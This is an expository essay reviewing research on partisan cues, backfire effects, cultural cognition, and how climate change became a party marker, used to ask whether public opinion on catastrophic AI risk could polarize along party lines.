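A label from the opposing party can influence a person's opinion more than one from their own. Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, ran survey experiments during the 2008 presidential election using endorsements from the candidates, John McCain and Barack Obama. A candidate's support for a policy did not persuade members of his own party, but it pushed members of the other party away from the policy. President Bush's endorsement likewise repelled Democrats without moving Republicans. When Nicholson named only the parties instead of the politicians,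 opinion did not polarize.

Ma and Miles (*Uncertain Signals*, 2025) found a similar asymmetry in Americans' opinions of a hypothetical trade agreement. Respondents who read that their own party opposed it, or that the other party supported it, became less supportive and more likely to look for further information. Favorable signals, such as support from their own party, changed little. The same cues had no significant effect on opinions about tax or youth employment policy. Ma and Miles suggest that bad signals about a trade agreement make people anxious about who will lose from it. If they are right, people might also respond more to bad signals than to good ones about a frightening new technology, but the trade result alone is not enough to show that.

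Dür and Schlipphak tested party cues in Spain and Germany on a proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States. Any cue from a party that respondents distrusted reduced their support for the agreement, whether the party was for or against it. "Out-party" is a looser idea in a country with several parties, though, because a party that someone does not vote for may be anything from their own party's coalition partner to its enemy.

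Anthony Fowler and William Howell, however, found that partisans moved toward the positions of the opposing party's leaders. Hertz (2021) found the same in *How Sensitive are Partisans to Out-Party Cues?*, a replication he published on his own website. Nicholson's results may differ partly because his respondents read the names of two candidates in the middle of a presidential campaign, when supporting a policy also meant siding with one candidate against the other.

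### Twenty-four issues, with and without the leader

*Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues* (2023), by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, is the most thorough test of hardening. It reports the four-group experiment on Trump and Biden voters described earlier, which the researchers ran in September 2021. They wrote 48 persuasive messages, one for each party's voters on each of the 24 issues. People answered on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the published analysis covers 22,499 answers from 4,531 people.

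MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes what a Trump voter might have read about waterboarding, an interrogation technique that simulates drowning. Some Trump voters read a leader cue, which was that Trump supported using it on suspected terrorists. Others read a message against it, some read both, and some read neither. The message cited a 2014 Senate report and argued that such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence, so the country would be breaking international law for mostly useless information.

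This factorial design lets researchers measure the message's effect separately among people who read the cue and people who did not. If loyalty to Trump leads his voters to ignore or discount arguments against him, the message should have a smaller effect on those who read the cue. If they treat his position and the message as separate considerations, the message should have about the same effect on both groups.

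Tappin and Rand wrote for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that the researchers had expected the cue to make people less receptive to the message. But the message moved opinion by a similar amount whether or not people had read the cue. The leader's position also moved opinion, often further than the message did. This pattern held across policy issues, demographic groups and types of leader cue. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced the main results from the study's data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that the results held up under several further checks.

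Testing many issues matters because the effect of a party label depends heavily on the issue. In *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects* (2022), Tappin reanalyzed earlier data and ran an experiment on 34 American policy issues. He estimated that the choice of issue alone could produce one-third to two-thirds as much variation in the effects of party cues as published studies show. Two researchers could therefore use identical methods, one on tariffs and one on assisted suicide, and report very different effects without either making a mistake. Cohen's conclusion about welfare and Bullock's about health insurance might both be correct.

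The experiment may have missed some hardening on the issues where a leader's position was best known. If Trump voters already knew his opinions, even those who read no cue may have resisted the message out of loyalty, which would make the message's effect equally small with and without the cue. Prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, because the cue did shift opinions and so must have told many respondents something new or reminded them of it.

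The researchers point out two other limits. Different messages might have produced different results, and the leaders' positions came without the justifications and talking points that partisan media normally supply. A voter who has heard a favorite television host explain Trump's reasons for waterboarding has answers to the Senate report that a bare statement of his position doesn't provide.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand also argue that cues influence people because they contain useful information, not because of blind loyalty. Their data fit that explanation but don't establish it. Supporters who move two points toward Trump out of loyalty, and then one point toward a good argument, would produce the same averages as supporters who treat his judgment as evidence. The experiment does count against the idea that a leader's position stops his supporters from considering the other side's arguments.

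### Can an argument backfire?

In a 2005 experiment on 130 students, reported in Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010), a correction made conservatives more certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The next year they tested more corrections on 197 students. One article contained the claim that President Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. Among conservatives, 36% of those who read only the claim agreed with it, compared with 67% of those who also read a correction. A correction about limits on stem cell research, which should have been unwelcome to liberals, had no significant effect on them. The 2006 study did not reproduce the Iraq result among conservatives as a whole.

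These findings became famous partly because they seemed to explain why political arguments fail to change people's minds. Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) tested how often corrections backfire, making people more confident in a false claim. Its five experiments, with more than 10,100 participants, corrected claims on 52 issues, chosen from polarized subjects where backfire should be most likely. None of the corrections backfired. An earlier draft covering 36 issues had reported backfire only on Iraq's weapons, and that result depended on how the question was worded.

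The wording of the original Iraq question could have affected the results. Participants had to say whether they agreed that Iraq had large stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the invasion but that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them before American troops arrived. A conservative who accepted from the correction that nobody had found such weapons could reasonably become more likely to agree with this statement, since it explains why the search failed. He would then count as a case of the correction backfiring, even though he had learned the fact in it.

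Nyhan and Reifler then worked with Wood and Porter on *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), which tested fact-checks of statements Trump made during the 2016 campaign. The fact-checks made people's factual beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, but had little effect on how people felt about him. Similarly, a Republican might accept an argument about the dangers of AI without thinking any better of the Democrats who made it.

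In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Guess and Coppock tested whether arguments about policy backfire. In three large survey experiments, they gave people information about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. The death penalty experiment revisited the 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, but compared randomly assigned groups instead of relying on people's reports of how their views had changed. People generally moved in the direction of the evidence, whatever they had believed at the start.

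Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* uses results like these to argue that people generally update in parallel, which explains how they can all learn and still disagree.

The theory concerns information, though, and a party label is a different kind of message. In vaccine experiments by Baxter-King and colleagues, including Coppock, partisan endorsements often made people less willing to take a vaccine, while nonpartisan information rarely divided the parties. "Parallel" also usually refers to movement in points on an opinion scale. On a probability scale, people can treat a warning identically and still end up further apart, as with the two listeners who started at 5% and 20%, so unequal movement doesn't prove that one group resisted.

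An argument could still backfire when a person deeply distrusts whoever is making it, but studies of corrections suggest that researchers would need a large sample and several questions to show this.

### The same science under two presidents

The experiment whose subject is closest to a scientific risk is about spraying orange trees with an antibiotic. Citrus greening, a bacterial disease that insects spread, has helped cut Florida's citrus production by 90% since 2005. Growers wanted to spray their trees with streptomycin, which doctors also use. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides in the United States, gave final approval on January 12, 2021, eight days before Trump left office. Public interest groups sued in March, and the EPA under Biden defended the decision in court with the same scientific evidence. Researchers could therefore truthfully attribute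 the same arguments to either administration.

Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, ran this test in the spring of 2024 with 5,566 Democrats from Prolific, a website that recruits survey participants. Testing Republicans would have required about as many participants, and Prolific did not have enough. Most participants had barely heard of the disease or the spraying, and rated their familiarity with each at about 15 out of 100. Everyone read a short introduction to both, but the control group, a fifth of the sample, read nothing about the dispute.

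The other participants read the objections, including the danger of breeding bacteria that antibiotics can't kill, and then five statements from EPA scientists that supported spraying. Half of them saw a text and a photograph that linked the EPA's position to Trump. The other half saw Biden's name and picture instead. Both halves read the same scientific statements.

In the Biden group, 28.6% wanted spraying to stay legal, compared with 21.1% in the Trump group. The Trump group also trusted the EPA's scientific evaluation less. Participants could divide a $1 bonus with a nonpartisan organization that opposes the spraying. The Trump group donated 39.4% of it and the Biden group donated 34.3%. The results did not depend on whether the text named the EPA or referred only to "the relevant regulatory agency", so Democrats' opinions of the EPA in particular probably did not cause them.

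In an earlier version of the paper, Burnitt and colleagues report that 46.9% of the control group wanted spraying to stay legal. Reading about the dispute lowered support even when Biden's EPA defended spraying, and the scientists' statements did not fully reassure participants who had just learned of the risks.

This experiment can't show whether the label made anyone less receptive to the scientific defense, because no group read the defense without a president's endorsement or the endorsement without the defense. Democrats might have turned against the spraying simply because Trump's administration approved it. They might also have given the scientific statements less weight. The lower trust scores favor the second explanation, but people who dislike a policy may trust the evidence for it less for that reason. Separating the two explanations would require a design like the one Tappin,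 Berinsky and Rand used.

The effects also did not clearly extend to what people would buy. Three days later, the researchers invited participants to a seemingly unrelated survey about grocery shopping, and 88% took part. They could choose between various amounts of cash and an $8 gift card for orange juice. On average, the Trump group valued the card at $1.69 and the Biden group at $1.61, which is not a significant difference. There was only weak evidence that people who rarely drank orange juice and people who drank a lot of it reacted in opposite ways.

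The EPA said a risk was small, so distrust of the out-party made these Democrats more concerned. The same distrust would make an out-party politician's warning less persuasive. If the finding carries over to AI, a president who calls its dangers exaggerated could make the other party's voters worry more, and a president who warns about them could make those voters worry less.

Outside experiments, people often learn which president a regulator serves under. Burnitt and colleagues searched Fox News, CNN and MSNBC transcripts from 2009 to 2024 and found that 53% of segments mentioning an EPA regulation also mentioned a presidential administration.

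### Why the experiments disagree

One reason the results differ is the strength of the cue. Druckman and colleagues found that opinion hardened against arguments only when participants read that the parties were far apart and united. Cohen's students also read about parties that had lined up on opposite sides, whereas Tappin, Berinsky and Rand mostly tested the effect of a leader's position. But Americans in 2021 already knew their parties were far apart, and arguments still moved them. So polarization probably doesn't always harden opinion, although it may on issues where people can see the whole party taking a side.

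The effect of a party label also depends on how much information people receive. Barber and Pope's respondents were given only a name and a position, while Bullock's were given a full article. Ordinary news is more like the article. *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of Rasmus Skytte's *The Effect of Real-News Party Cues* (2025), reports that people barely changed their policy views after seeing party cues as they occur in news coverage. Real stories contain more about the policy than most experimental texts do, and their cues are often subtle or ambiguous. Cues in partisan talk shows and social media posts are much less subtle, so Skytte's result may not apply to people who get their political news there.

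People learn little from a party label when they already know an issue and their party's position on it, but people new to an issue may have little else to rely on. Solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is one such unfamiliar issue. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* randomly varied the messenger's party, along with other features of the message. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party 1.03 points more than one from the other party, and Democrats 1.26 points more. Support for the technology itself rose by only 0.37 and 0.41 points, about a third as much.

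The experiments also differ in where they put the party label. In Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's 24-issue experiment, the party leader opposed an argument that carried no label, while in the citrus and geoengineering experiments the label belonged to the people making the case. A Republican who hears an unaffiliated scientist warn about AI after Trump has dismissed the danger is in a situation like the 24-issue experiment, and the evidence suggests that the scientist can still shift her view. If a Democratic senator gives the same warning, the Republican has a reason to doubt the speaker, and the 24-issue experiment is much weaker evidence that she will be persuaded.

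## When a risk becomes a test of loyalty

A Republican who ignores a Democratic senator's warning may doubt the senator, or she may be protecting her standing among friends who would think less of her for agreeing. Kahan's theory of identity-protective reasoning explains why the second motive could make sense and how opinions about some risks become signs of group membership.

### Why siding with the group can make sense

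Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) argue in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus* that nobody alters the course of climate change or the siting of a nuclear waste dump by their own vote, shopping or arguments. But a person's opinion on such a subject can greatly alter how others judge their character, and people rely on close ties for comfort and material help. The paper therefore calls a habit of siding with the group "individually rational, if collectively disastrous", because each person keeps their friends while the public as a whole may get the risk wrong.

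As an invented example, suppose that avoiding an AI catastrophe is worth $10 million to a listener, and that her vote and conversations have a one in 50 million chance of deciding whether it happens. A correct belief is then worth 20 cents to her, easily less than one relative's good opinion. But if she values the safety of 300 million other Americans as highly as her own, the same belief is worth $60 million. Siding with the group is therefore rational only for someone who cares mostly about herself and the people close to her.

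Kahan and colleagues describe habits of mind, so their theory doesn't require anyone to make this calculation. Such habits would explain why people side with their group even in anonymous surveys.

The theory could easily predict more conflict than there is, because people always have group loyalties but fight over very few risks. Americans of every outlook accept medical X-rays and live near high-voltage power lines without much argument. Kahan argues that group loyalty normally helps people agree. Nobody can check all the science they depend on, so people learn from those around them which experts to trust. A group that kept misleading its members about something like medicine would not last long, so different groups usually end up trusting the same science.

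Kahan and colleagues think this breaks down when advocates tie a position on a risk to contempt for another group. They call the slogans and images that do this "culturally antagonistic memes". To members of the insulted group, accepting the evidence then seems to mean accepting the insult too. Without this part of the explanation, Kahan and colleagues admit, their model would be "in danger of explaining everything and hence nothing".

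Kahan's experiments mostly sort people by cultural outlook instead of party. Respondents rate statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives", and their answers place them on two scales. One runs from hierarchical (favoring traditional roles and ranks) to egalitarian. The other runs from individualist (people should look after themselves) to communitarian (society should look after its members). The sharpest disputes tend to be between hierarchical individualists, who are skeptical of most environmental and technological risks, and egalitarian communitarians, who worry about them. These groups only partly overlap with the parties.

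### Balanced information about nanotechnology

In the 2000s, polls found that few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the molecular scale. Those who said they did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Many commentators expected support to grow as more people heard about it. Kahan and four co-authors tested that expectation in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

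A research brief from the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) describes a survey of 1,850 Americans in which some read nothing about nanotechnology and others read balanced information about its risks and benefits. About 80% of the sample had heard little or nothing of the technology beforehand, yet 90% had an opinion from the start on whether its risks or benefits were greater. The brief attributes this to a quick emotional reaction.

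People who read the information divided along cultural lines, much as people do over environmental and technological risks in general. If familiarity led to support, they should have become more favorable as a group. The researchers concluded that familiarity had not produced the support seen in earlier polls. People who like technology tend both to read about it and to approve of it.

The text divided readers even though it had no party labels or insults and its subject was new and technical. Identity is one possible reason, but readers' prior beliefs about industry could also have divided them. The division in this survey experiment did not become a public quarrel. Eight years later, Kahan and colleagues listed nanotechnology in consumer products among the risks that no sizeable cultural group in the United States was fighting over.

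### Swapping the advocates for a vaccine

The human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and causes cervical cancer. After American regulators approved a vaccine in 2006, health officials recommended it for all girls aged 11 or 12, and states began to consider requiring it for school. While legislatures were debating this, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) ran an experiment on 1,538 American adults, reported in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*

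One group read no arguments. A second read an argument on each side, credited only to "two opposing policy experts". The argument in favor was that the vaccine protects against the strains behind 70% of these cancers. The argument against was that vaccinated girls would feel falsely secure and have more unprotected sex. A third, much larger group read the same two arguments, each with a photograph of a fictional expert and a list of his books. Earlier tests had confirmed that readers could guess each man's values from these. They saw the expert credited with *The War on American Manhood* as a hierarchical individualist, and the one credited with *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia* as an egalitarian communitarian. The researchers assigned the experts to the arguments at random.

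Respondents then rated the vaccine's risks and benefits. On the combined four-point scale below, a higher number means that risk outweighs benefit. The figures are a statistical model's estimates for a typical member of each group.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments from unnamed experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
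| Each argument from the expert readers would expect | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| The same experts with the arguments swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

Balanced arguments more than tripled the gap. Both groups saw more risk after reading them, but the increase was larger among hierarchical individualists. The evidence that the arguments widened the gap is fairly thin, because neither cultural scale made a statistically significant difference to the arguments' effect by itself, although the two together did.

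The experts' apparent values made a clearer difference. When the expert who shared a reader's values took the unexpected side, the gap between the groups nearly vanished. About half of that change came from egalitarian communitarians, who moved away from the health officials' view, becoming more worried about the vaccine when an expert like them opposed it.

Because the experiment labeled the speaker, it doesn't show which readers were protecting their standing and which simply found someone who shared their values more credible.

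### Two vaccines, one quarrel

Kahan's best evidence from outside the laboratory is a comparison of the HPV vaccine with the hepatitis B vaccine. Both protect against a sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer. Public health agencies in nearly every state added the hepatitis B vaccine to the list of required childhood vaccines without much controversy, even though adolescents were receiving it at the time. Most parents first heard of it from their child's doctor. While legislatures were fighting over the HPV vaccine, more than 90% of children were getting the hepatitis B vaccine.

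To establish itself before a competitor's product arrived, Merck sought fast-track approval of its HPV vaccine for girls only and paid for a campaign to make states require it by law. Parents therefore learned about the vaccine from political news, where commentators called it the "slut shot" and the "virgin vaccine". Dozens of states rejected the requirement in 2007 and 2008. Texas lawmakers overturned their governor's order to require the vaccine, and New Mexico's governor vetoed a bill that would have required it. Kahan and Landrum (2017) infer that Merck's decisions together probably turned the vaccine into a group conflict.

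The comparison makes it hard to argue that a vaccine against a sexually transmitted disease was bound to divide Americans. But it is only one pair of cases, and the vaccines differed in more than how they reached the public. One was only for girls and was from the start part of a fight over sex education and parental authority.

### Linking Zika to climate change and immigration

In the spring of 2016, the Zika virus was spreading in Latin America and causing birth defects. Americans of different outlooks did not yet disagree about it, so Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues could try to create a disagreement. They gave 2,400 American adults one of three news stories. All three contained the same health information, including advice on sex and pregnancy from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The first contained little else. The second opened with an environmental group warning that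 global warming could spread Zika, and the third with an anti-immigration group warning that immigrants could.

Respondents then said how much risk they thought Zika posed and how worried they were that it would reach them. The table shows their average concern, in standard deviations from the whole sample's average.

| Story | Egalitarian communitarians | Hierarchical individualists |
|---|---|---|
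| Public health | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Global warming | 0.25 | −0.49 |
| Illegal immigration | −0.05 | 0.16 |

The groups differed somewhat even after the plain health story. The global warming story widened the gap, and the immigration story reversed it. The gap widened only because hierarchical individualists became less worried after the global warming story, while egalitarian communitarians, the people most sympathetic to the cause, did not become any more worried. After the immigration story, hierarchical individualists worried more than they had after the health story, and egalitarian communitarians worried less.

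Each of these stories added both an argument and the name of the group making it, so the experiment can't separate a backfire from the effect of the label alone. The results also did not appear when the researchers sorted people by left-right politics instead of cultural outlook. The experiment is therefore evidence that a risk can get drawn into an unrelated conflict, but much weaker evidence that a party label would have the same effect.

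The stories did not change support for measures against the virus, such as more money for the CDC. Most respondents already favored these measures, which left little room for a change. Kahan and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure might eventually move policy opinions too, but their study could not test that because each respondent read only one story.

Misinformed answers followed the same pattern. Among respondents who scored well on a test of science comprehension, those who read the story in which fear of Zika suited their group were 27 percentage points more likely to say, wrongly, that Europe had an outbreak than those who read the story in which it did not. The difference was about 4 points among people with average scores. The same high scorers were also more likely to say that infected people always have symptoms. That error understates the danger, because people without symptoms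 can pass the virus on.

Kahan and colleagues considered this their strongest evidence that the stories had led people to reason on behalf of their group. That interpretation assumes that better reasoners are more partisan, which later researchers have disputed.

### Does skill with numbers widen the divide?

If people use their reasoning to protect their standing, good reasoners should be especially good at it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, using a small table of invented results that is easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a similar example. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so on these figures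 gun control looks helpful. Many people instead compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime.

People who were good with numbers read such a table correctly much more often than others when it described a treatment for skin rashes. But when the same figures described a gun-control law, people divided along political lines, and those best with numbers divided the most. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people use their skill selectively. For instance, they might accept a first impression they like and check the arithmetic only when they dislike it.

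Several teams then tried to repeat the result. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning in general but no larger divide among the numerate. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, found the same among 746 Western Europeans asked about immigration. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, committed to their analysis before collecting data. They did not find the pattern either, according to *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, a later paper that Persson co-wrote.

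Kahan thought the comparisons were unfair. He complained in an email, which the statistician Gelman (2018) posted on his blog, that one of these studies differed from his own in its number of participants and in how widely they varied in numeracy and ideology. A small sample with few highly numerate conservatives could easily miss a real effect.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed a study to answer that complaint. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, about twice as many as in the original study, and asked one of its authors beforehand whether the panel was good enough. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. The researchers reversed the rows at random, so the correct answer suited each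 participant's politics about half the time.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. Numerate participants did better whether or not the answer suited their politics, and by almost exactly the same amount in both cases. On gun control, the original topic, people with below-average numeracy showed a clear political bias and people with above-average numeracy showed almost none, although that difference was too uncertain to rely on.

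Stagnaro and colleagues also counted earlier attempts to reproduce the result. One independent team, in Australia, had reproduced it, six had not, and three, including Persson's, had mixed findings. Later research on climate change also leans against the result. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, more numerate participants were better at distinguishing the findings of two invented studies, but the test of whether they were more biased toward their own side was inconclusive. Cho, Cokely and colleagues (2024) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Numeracy does not polarize climate change judgments*.

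So the claim that mathematical skill widens the divide probably doesn't hold in general. These results don't refute the Zika study, which used a different test (of science comprehension), but they are a reason to trust its most striking finding less.

The political bias itself has held up. Stagnaro and colleagues still found a bias of about 8 points after accounting for participants' earlier beliefs about the policy, which had a separate effect of about 6 points. Thaler found a 9-point bias with a very different method. The effect is real but far too small to make people immune to evidence.

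The evidence for the bias is stronger than the evidence for Kahan's explanation of it. These experiments varied who was speaking, what the risk was linked to, or which conclusion the numbers supported, but none varied how much an answer could hurt someone's standing with their friends. A direct test would tell some respondents that people close to them would see their answers, or would compare people with similar politics whose friends hold different views.

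### A conflict with no news in it

A more recent experiment suggests that people don't need to hear any argument. In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) asked 12,960 Americans about ten subjects, five economic and five cultural. Some questions were about policy, such as abortion or the estate tax, and some were about facts, such as how often immigrants commit crimes.

The control group answered these questions first. Everyone else first chose, from a list, the group that they and people like them found most threatening. A random half of these respondents saw a list of economic groups, including billionaires who evade taxes, trade union activists and people who would rather claim welfare than work. The other half saw a list of cultural groups, including evangelicals, supporters of Black Lives Matter and supporters of the National Rifle Association. Both halves then described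 the people who shared their fear and said which subjects they expected the two sides to disagree on. To keep the surveys similar, the control group answered questions about threatening animals.

Naming an enemy made people disagree more about subjects such as abortion and taxes, though it gave them no information about those subjects. The gap between economic progressives and economic conservatives, averaged over all ten subjects, was 20% larger when respondents had just thought about an economic enemy. The cultural list widened the gap between cultural groups by 10%. For particular kinds of question, the increase ranged from 8% to 35%. These are percentages of an existing gap, so the absolute changes were modest, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. That is still large for a change in the order of the questions.

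The researchers' explanation is stereotyping. Someone who is thinking about a conflict sees herself as a member of one side and shifts her opinions toward a stereotype of what that side believes, which exaggerates real differences between the sides. In their model, the shift is the person's general leaning multiplied by the distance between the two sides on that question. For example, someone with a moderately progressive leaning of 0.5 would move one point on a question where the sides are two points apart, but only 0.2 points where they are 0.4 apart.

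The data fit this. Groups moved further apart on the questions that most divided them in the control group. People who expected disagreement on fewer than three of the ten subjects ended up closer together than comparable people in the control group. This second comparison is less reliable, because the researchers sorted people by answers they gave after thinking about their enemy.

The model also explains why some people crossed the usual political lines. About a third of respondents had mixed loyalties, such as distrusting big business but cherishing traditional values, or the reverse. A churchgoing worker who has just been thinking about tax-dodging billionaires sees herself as on the workers' side and leans progressive on many subjects, including some unrelated to taxes. If she has been thinking about a cultural enemy, she sees herself as a religious conservative and leans the other way.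 After the cultural list, mixed respondents who were culturally progressive were noticeably more progressive overall than those who were culturally conservative. After the economic list, that difference almost disappeared.

Gennaioli and colleagues argue that correcting people's factual beliefs may do little, or even backfire, while they are still thinking about a conflict. Their experiment did not test this, since participants read no facts. It also did not test party labels, since the lists did not mention parties. The results held among independents and after the researchers accounted for party membership.

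### How far AI risk resembles these cases

Catastrophic AI risk is unfamiliar and technical, as nanotechnology was. Many people use chatbots, but that gives them little evidence about whether a future system could escape human control. The nanotechnology experiment suggests that they will form opinions anyway, and that balanced information won't necessarily lead them to agree.

The risk of an AI catastrophe is also remote from daily choices, so Kahan's reasoning fits it better than it fits his own examples. A parent who misjudges the HPV vaccine may leave her daughter unprotected, and a traveler who misjudges Zika may infect a pregnant partner. They have a personal reason to get the facts right, which could compete with loyalty to a group. People have no such reason to judge the chance of an AI catastrophe correctly, because being right would not protect them.

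People have a reason to adopt their group's view, though, only if disagreeing could hurt their relationships. Anderson and Bishop found Republicans and Democrats almost equally concerned about AI, so few Americans can yet expect to lose a friend over it. Gennaioli and colleagues argue that conflict leads people to exaggerate real differences between groups, so a small difference also leaves them little to exaggerate. This is less reassuring if people think the parties differ more on AI than they do, as they did about the environment in the survey described earlier.

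AI risk also has no obvious place in existing partisan disputes. Kahan's earlier work suggests that individualists would dismiss it, because taking it seriously invites regulation of business, but so far their party does not look any less worried than the other. Perhaps nobody has yet attached partisan insults to the issue, or perhaps it pulls conservatives both ways, since many of them also distrust large technology companies. A warning about billionaires gambling with everyone's safety could put the churchgoing worker on the same side as progressives, but adding complaints about racist algorithms might lose her support. This is a guess about how the results of the enemy experiment would carry over, since AI was not among its ten subjects.

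In one respect, AI risk is more vulnerable to polarization than the vaccines were. Parents of every outlook could ask a doctor they knew about hepatitis B, and the doctor could point to an official recommendation. There is no comparable person to ask about catastrophic AI risk, and experts disagree about how likely it is. In Kahan's account, groups normally come to agree because each has members who can recognize sound science, which is harder when the science is unsettled.

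Nor does the present agreement guarantee much. The HPV vaccine went from regulatory approval to defeat in dozens of states in about two years.

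## How climate change became a party marker

The party divide over global warming took nearly twenty years to develop. In 1990, 2000 and 2010, Gallup asked Americans how much they personally worried about six environmental problems, including air pollution, the loss of tropical rainforests and global warming. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, found virtually no difference between Republicans, Democrats and independents on any of the six in 1990. She also combined each person's answers into a score from 0 to 18 and adjusted for age, education, income, race and gender. A liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, 2.1 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010.

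Gallup has also asked since 1997 when the effects of global warming will begin. The table gives the percentage of each party who said the effects had already begun. The figures up to 2016 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), and the latest ones come from Gallup.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52 | 48 | 4 |
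| 2001 | 61 | 49 | 12 |
| 2008 | 76 | 42 | 34 |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 |
| 2016 | 75 | 41 | 34 |
| 2026 | 82 | 28 | 54 |

UPI (2026) reported a margin of error of 4 points for the latest poll of 1,000 adults. That implies a margin of about 7 points among members of either party alone, so a small change between two polls could easily be sampling error.

Democrats moved further than Republicans, although people usually attribute the divide to Republican doubt. Of the 50 points by which the gap grew, 30 came from Democrats becoming more convinced and 20 from Republicans becoming less so. Before 2008 the difference was larger, with Democrats up 24 points and Republicans down 6. But Republicans moved further on whether human pollution is the main cause of warming, with agreement falling 24 points among Republicans between 2001 and 2026 and rising 18 among Democrats.

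The Pew Research Center finds a 54-point gap between the parties on the cause of warming, compared with Gallup's 62. According to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026), 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans blame human activity. Pew's party figures include people who lean toward a party, and its survey lets people answer that they aren't sure, which 17% did. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans want more federal climate policy. Pew has asked that question for a decade, and the gap has never been below 51 points.

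Climate change now divides the parties more than most subjects people consider partisan. In 2017, 66% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans told Gallup they worried a great deal about global warming. The parties were within 30 points of each other on illegal immigration and race relations.

Part of the gap probably comes from people who switched parties without changing their views on climate change, but these polls can't show how much because they interview different people each year.

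### Politicians divided first

Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, describes how Congress once cooperated on clean air. In 1970 the Senate passed amendments to the Clean Air Act unanimously, and only one member of the House opposed them. In 1990 the House passed another set by 401 votes to 25, and Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, cosponsored the bill. By 2015 Inhofe chaired the Senate's environment committee, and that February he brought a snowball into the chamber to cast doubt on reports that 2014 had been the warmest year on record.

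The parties never fully cooperated on the environment. Researchers who studied votes in Congress in the 1970s already found Democrats more favorable to environmental measures than Republicans, when party made little difference to what ordinary people thought. Between 1990 and 1997, conservatives organized against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions, and disputed the science as well as the cost. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and his colleagues polled Americans before and after the 1997 debate over the treaty. They found that overall opinion barely changed, but that a party divide began to form as people took their views from the leaders they trusted.

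Democrats then adopted the issue as their own. Al Gore, the former vice president and the party's 2000 presidential candidate, presented the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize the next year with the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. By 2012 the Democratic platform called climate change one of the biggest threats of the generation. The Republican platform mentioned it only in a complaint that President Obama's security strategy used the word "climate" more often than "Al Qaeda".

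Republicans who departed from their party's position on climate change took a political risk. Representative Bob Inglis advocated a carbon tax and then lost his primary in 2010, as Stecuła, Cook and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation*. Party leaders were therefore sending voters clear cues by about 2010. Researchers disagree about which leaders did most to divide the public and how much businesses and activists outside Congress contributed.

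### Organized denial

The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright emphasize a campaign against climate science. Dunlap and colleagues describe a "denial countermovement" of fossil fuel companies, conservative think tanks and their donors, conservative media and a few contrarian scientists. Stecuła and colleagues cite an analysis of 91 such organizations that found just over $900 million in annual funding for all their work, which for many of them included other subjects.

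The campaign's main message was that scientists disagreed. Journalists helped spread it by giving both sides equal weight in the name of balance. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* cites a study that found American newspapers used twice as many words suggesting uncertainty as Spanish ones in 2001 and 2007.

Gallup's figures fit this account best after Obama's election, when Congress was considering a law to limit emissions and the campaign against it intensified. In 2008, 54% of Republicans thought most scientists believed global warming was occurring. By 2010, 38% did, while the share among Democrats fell from 75% to 68%.

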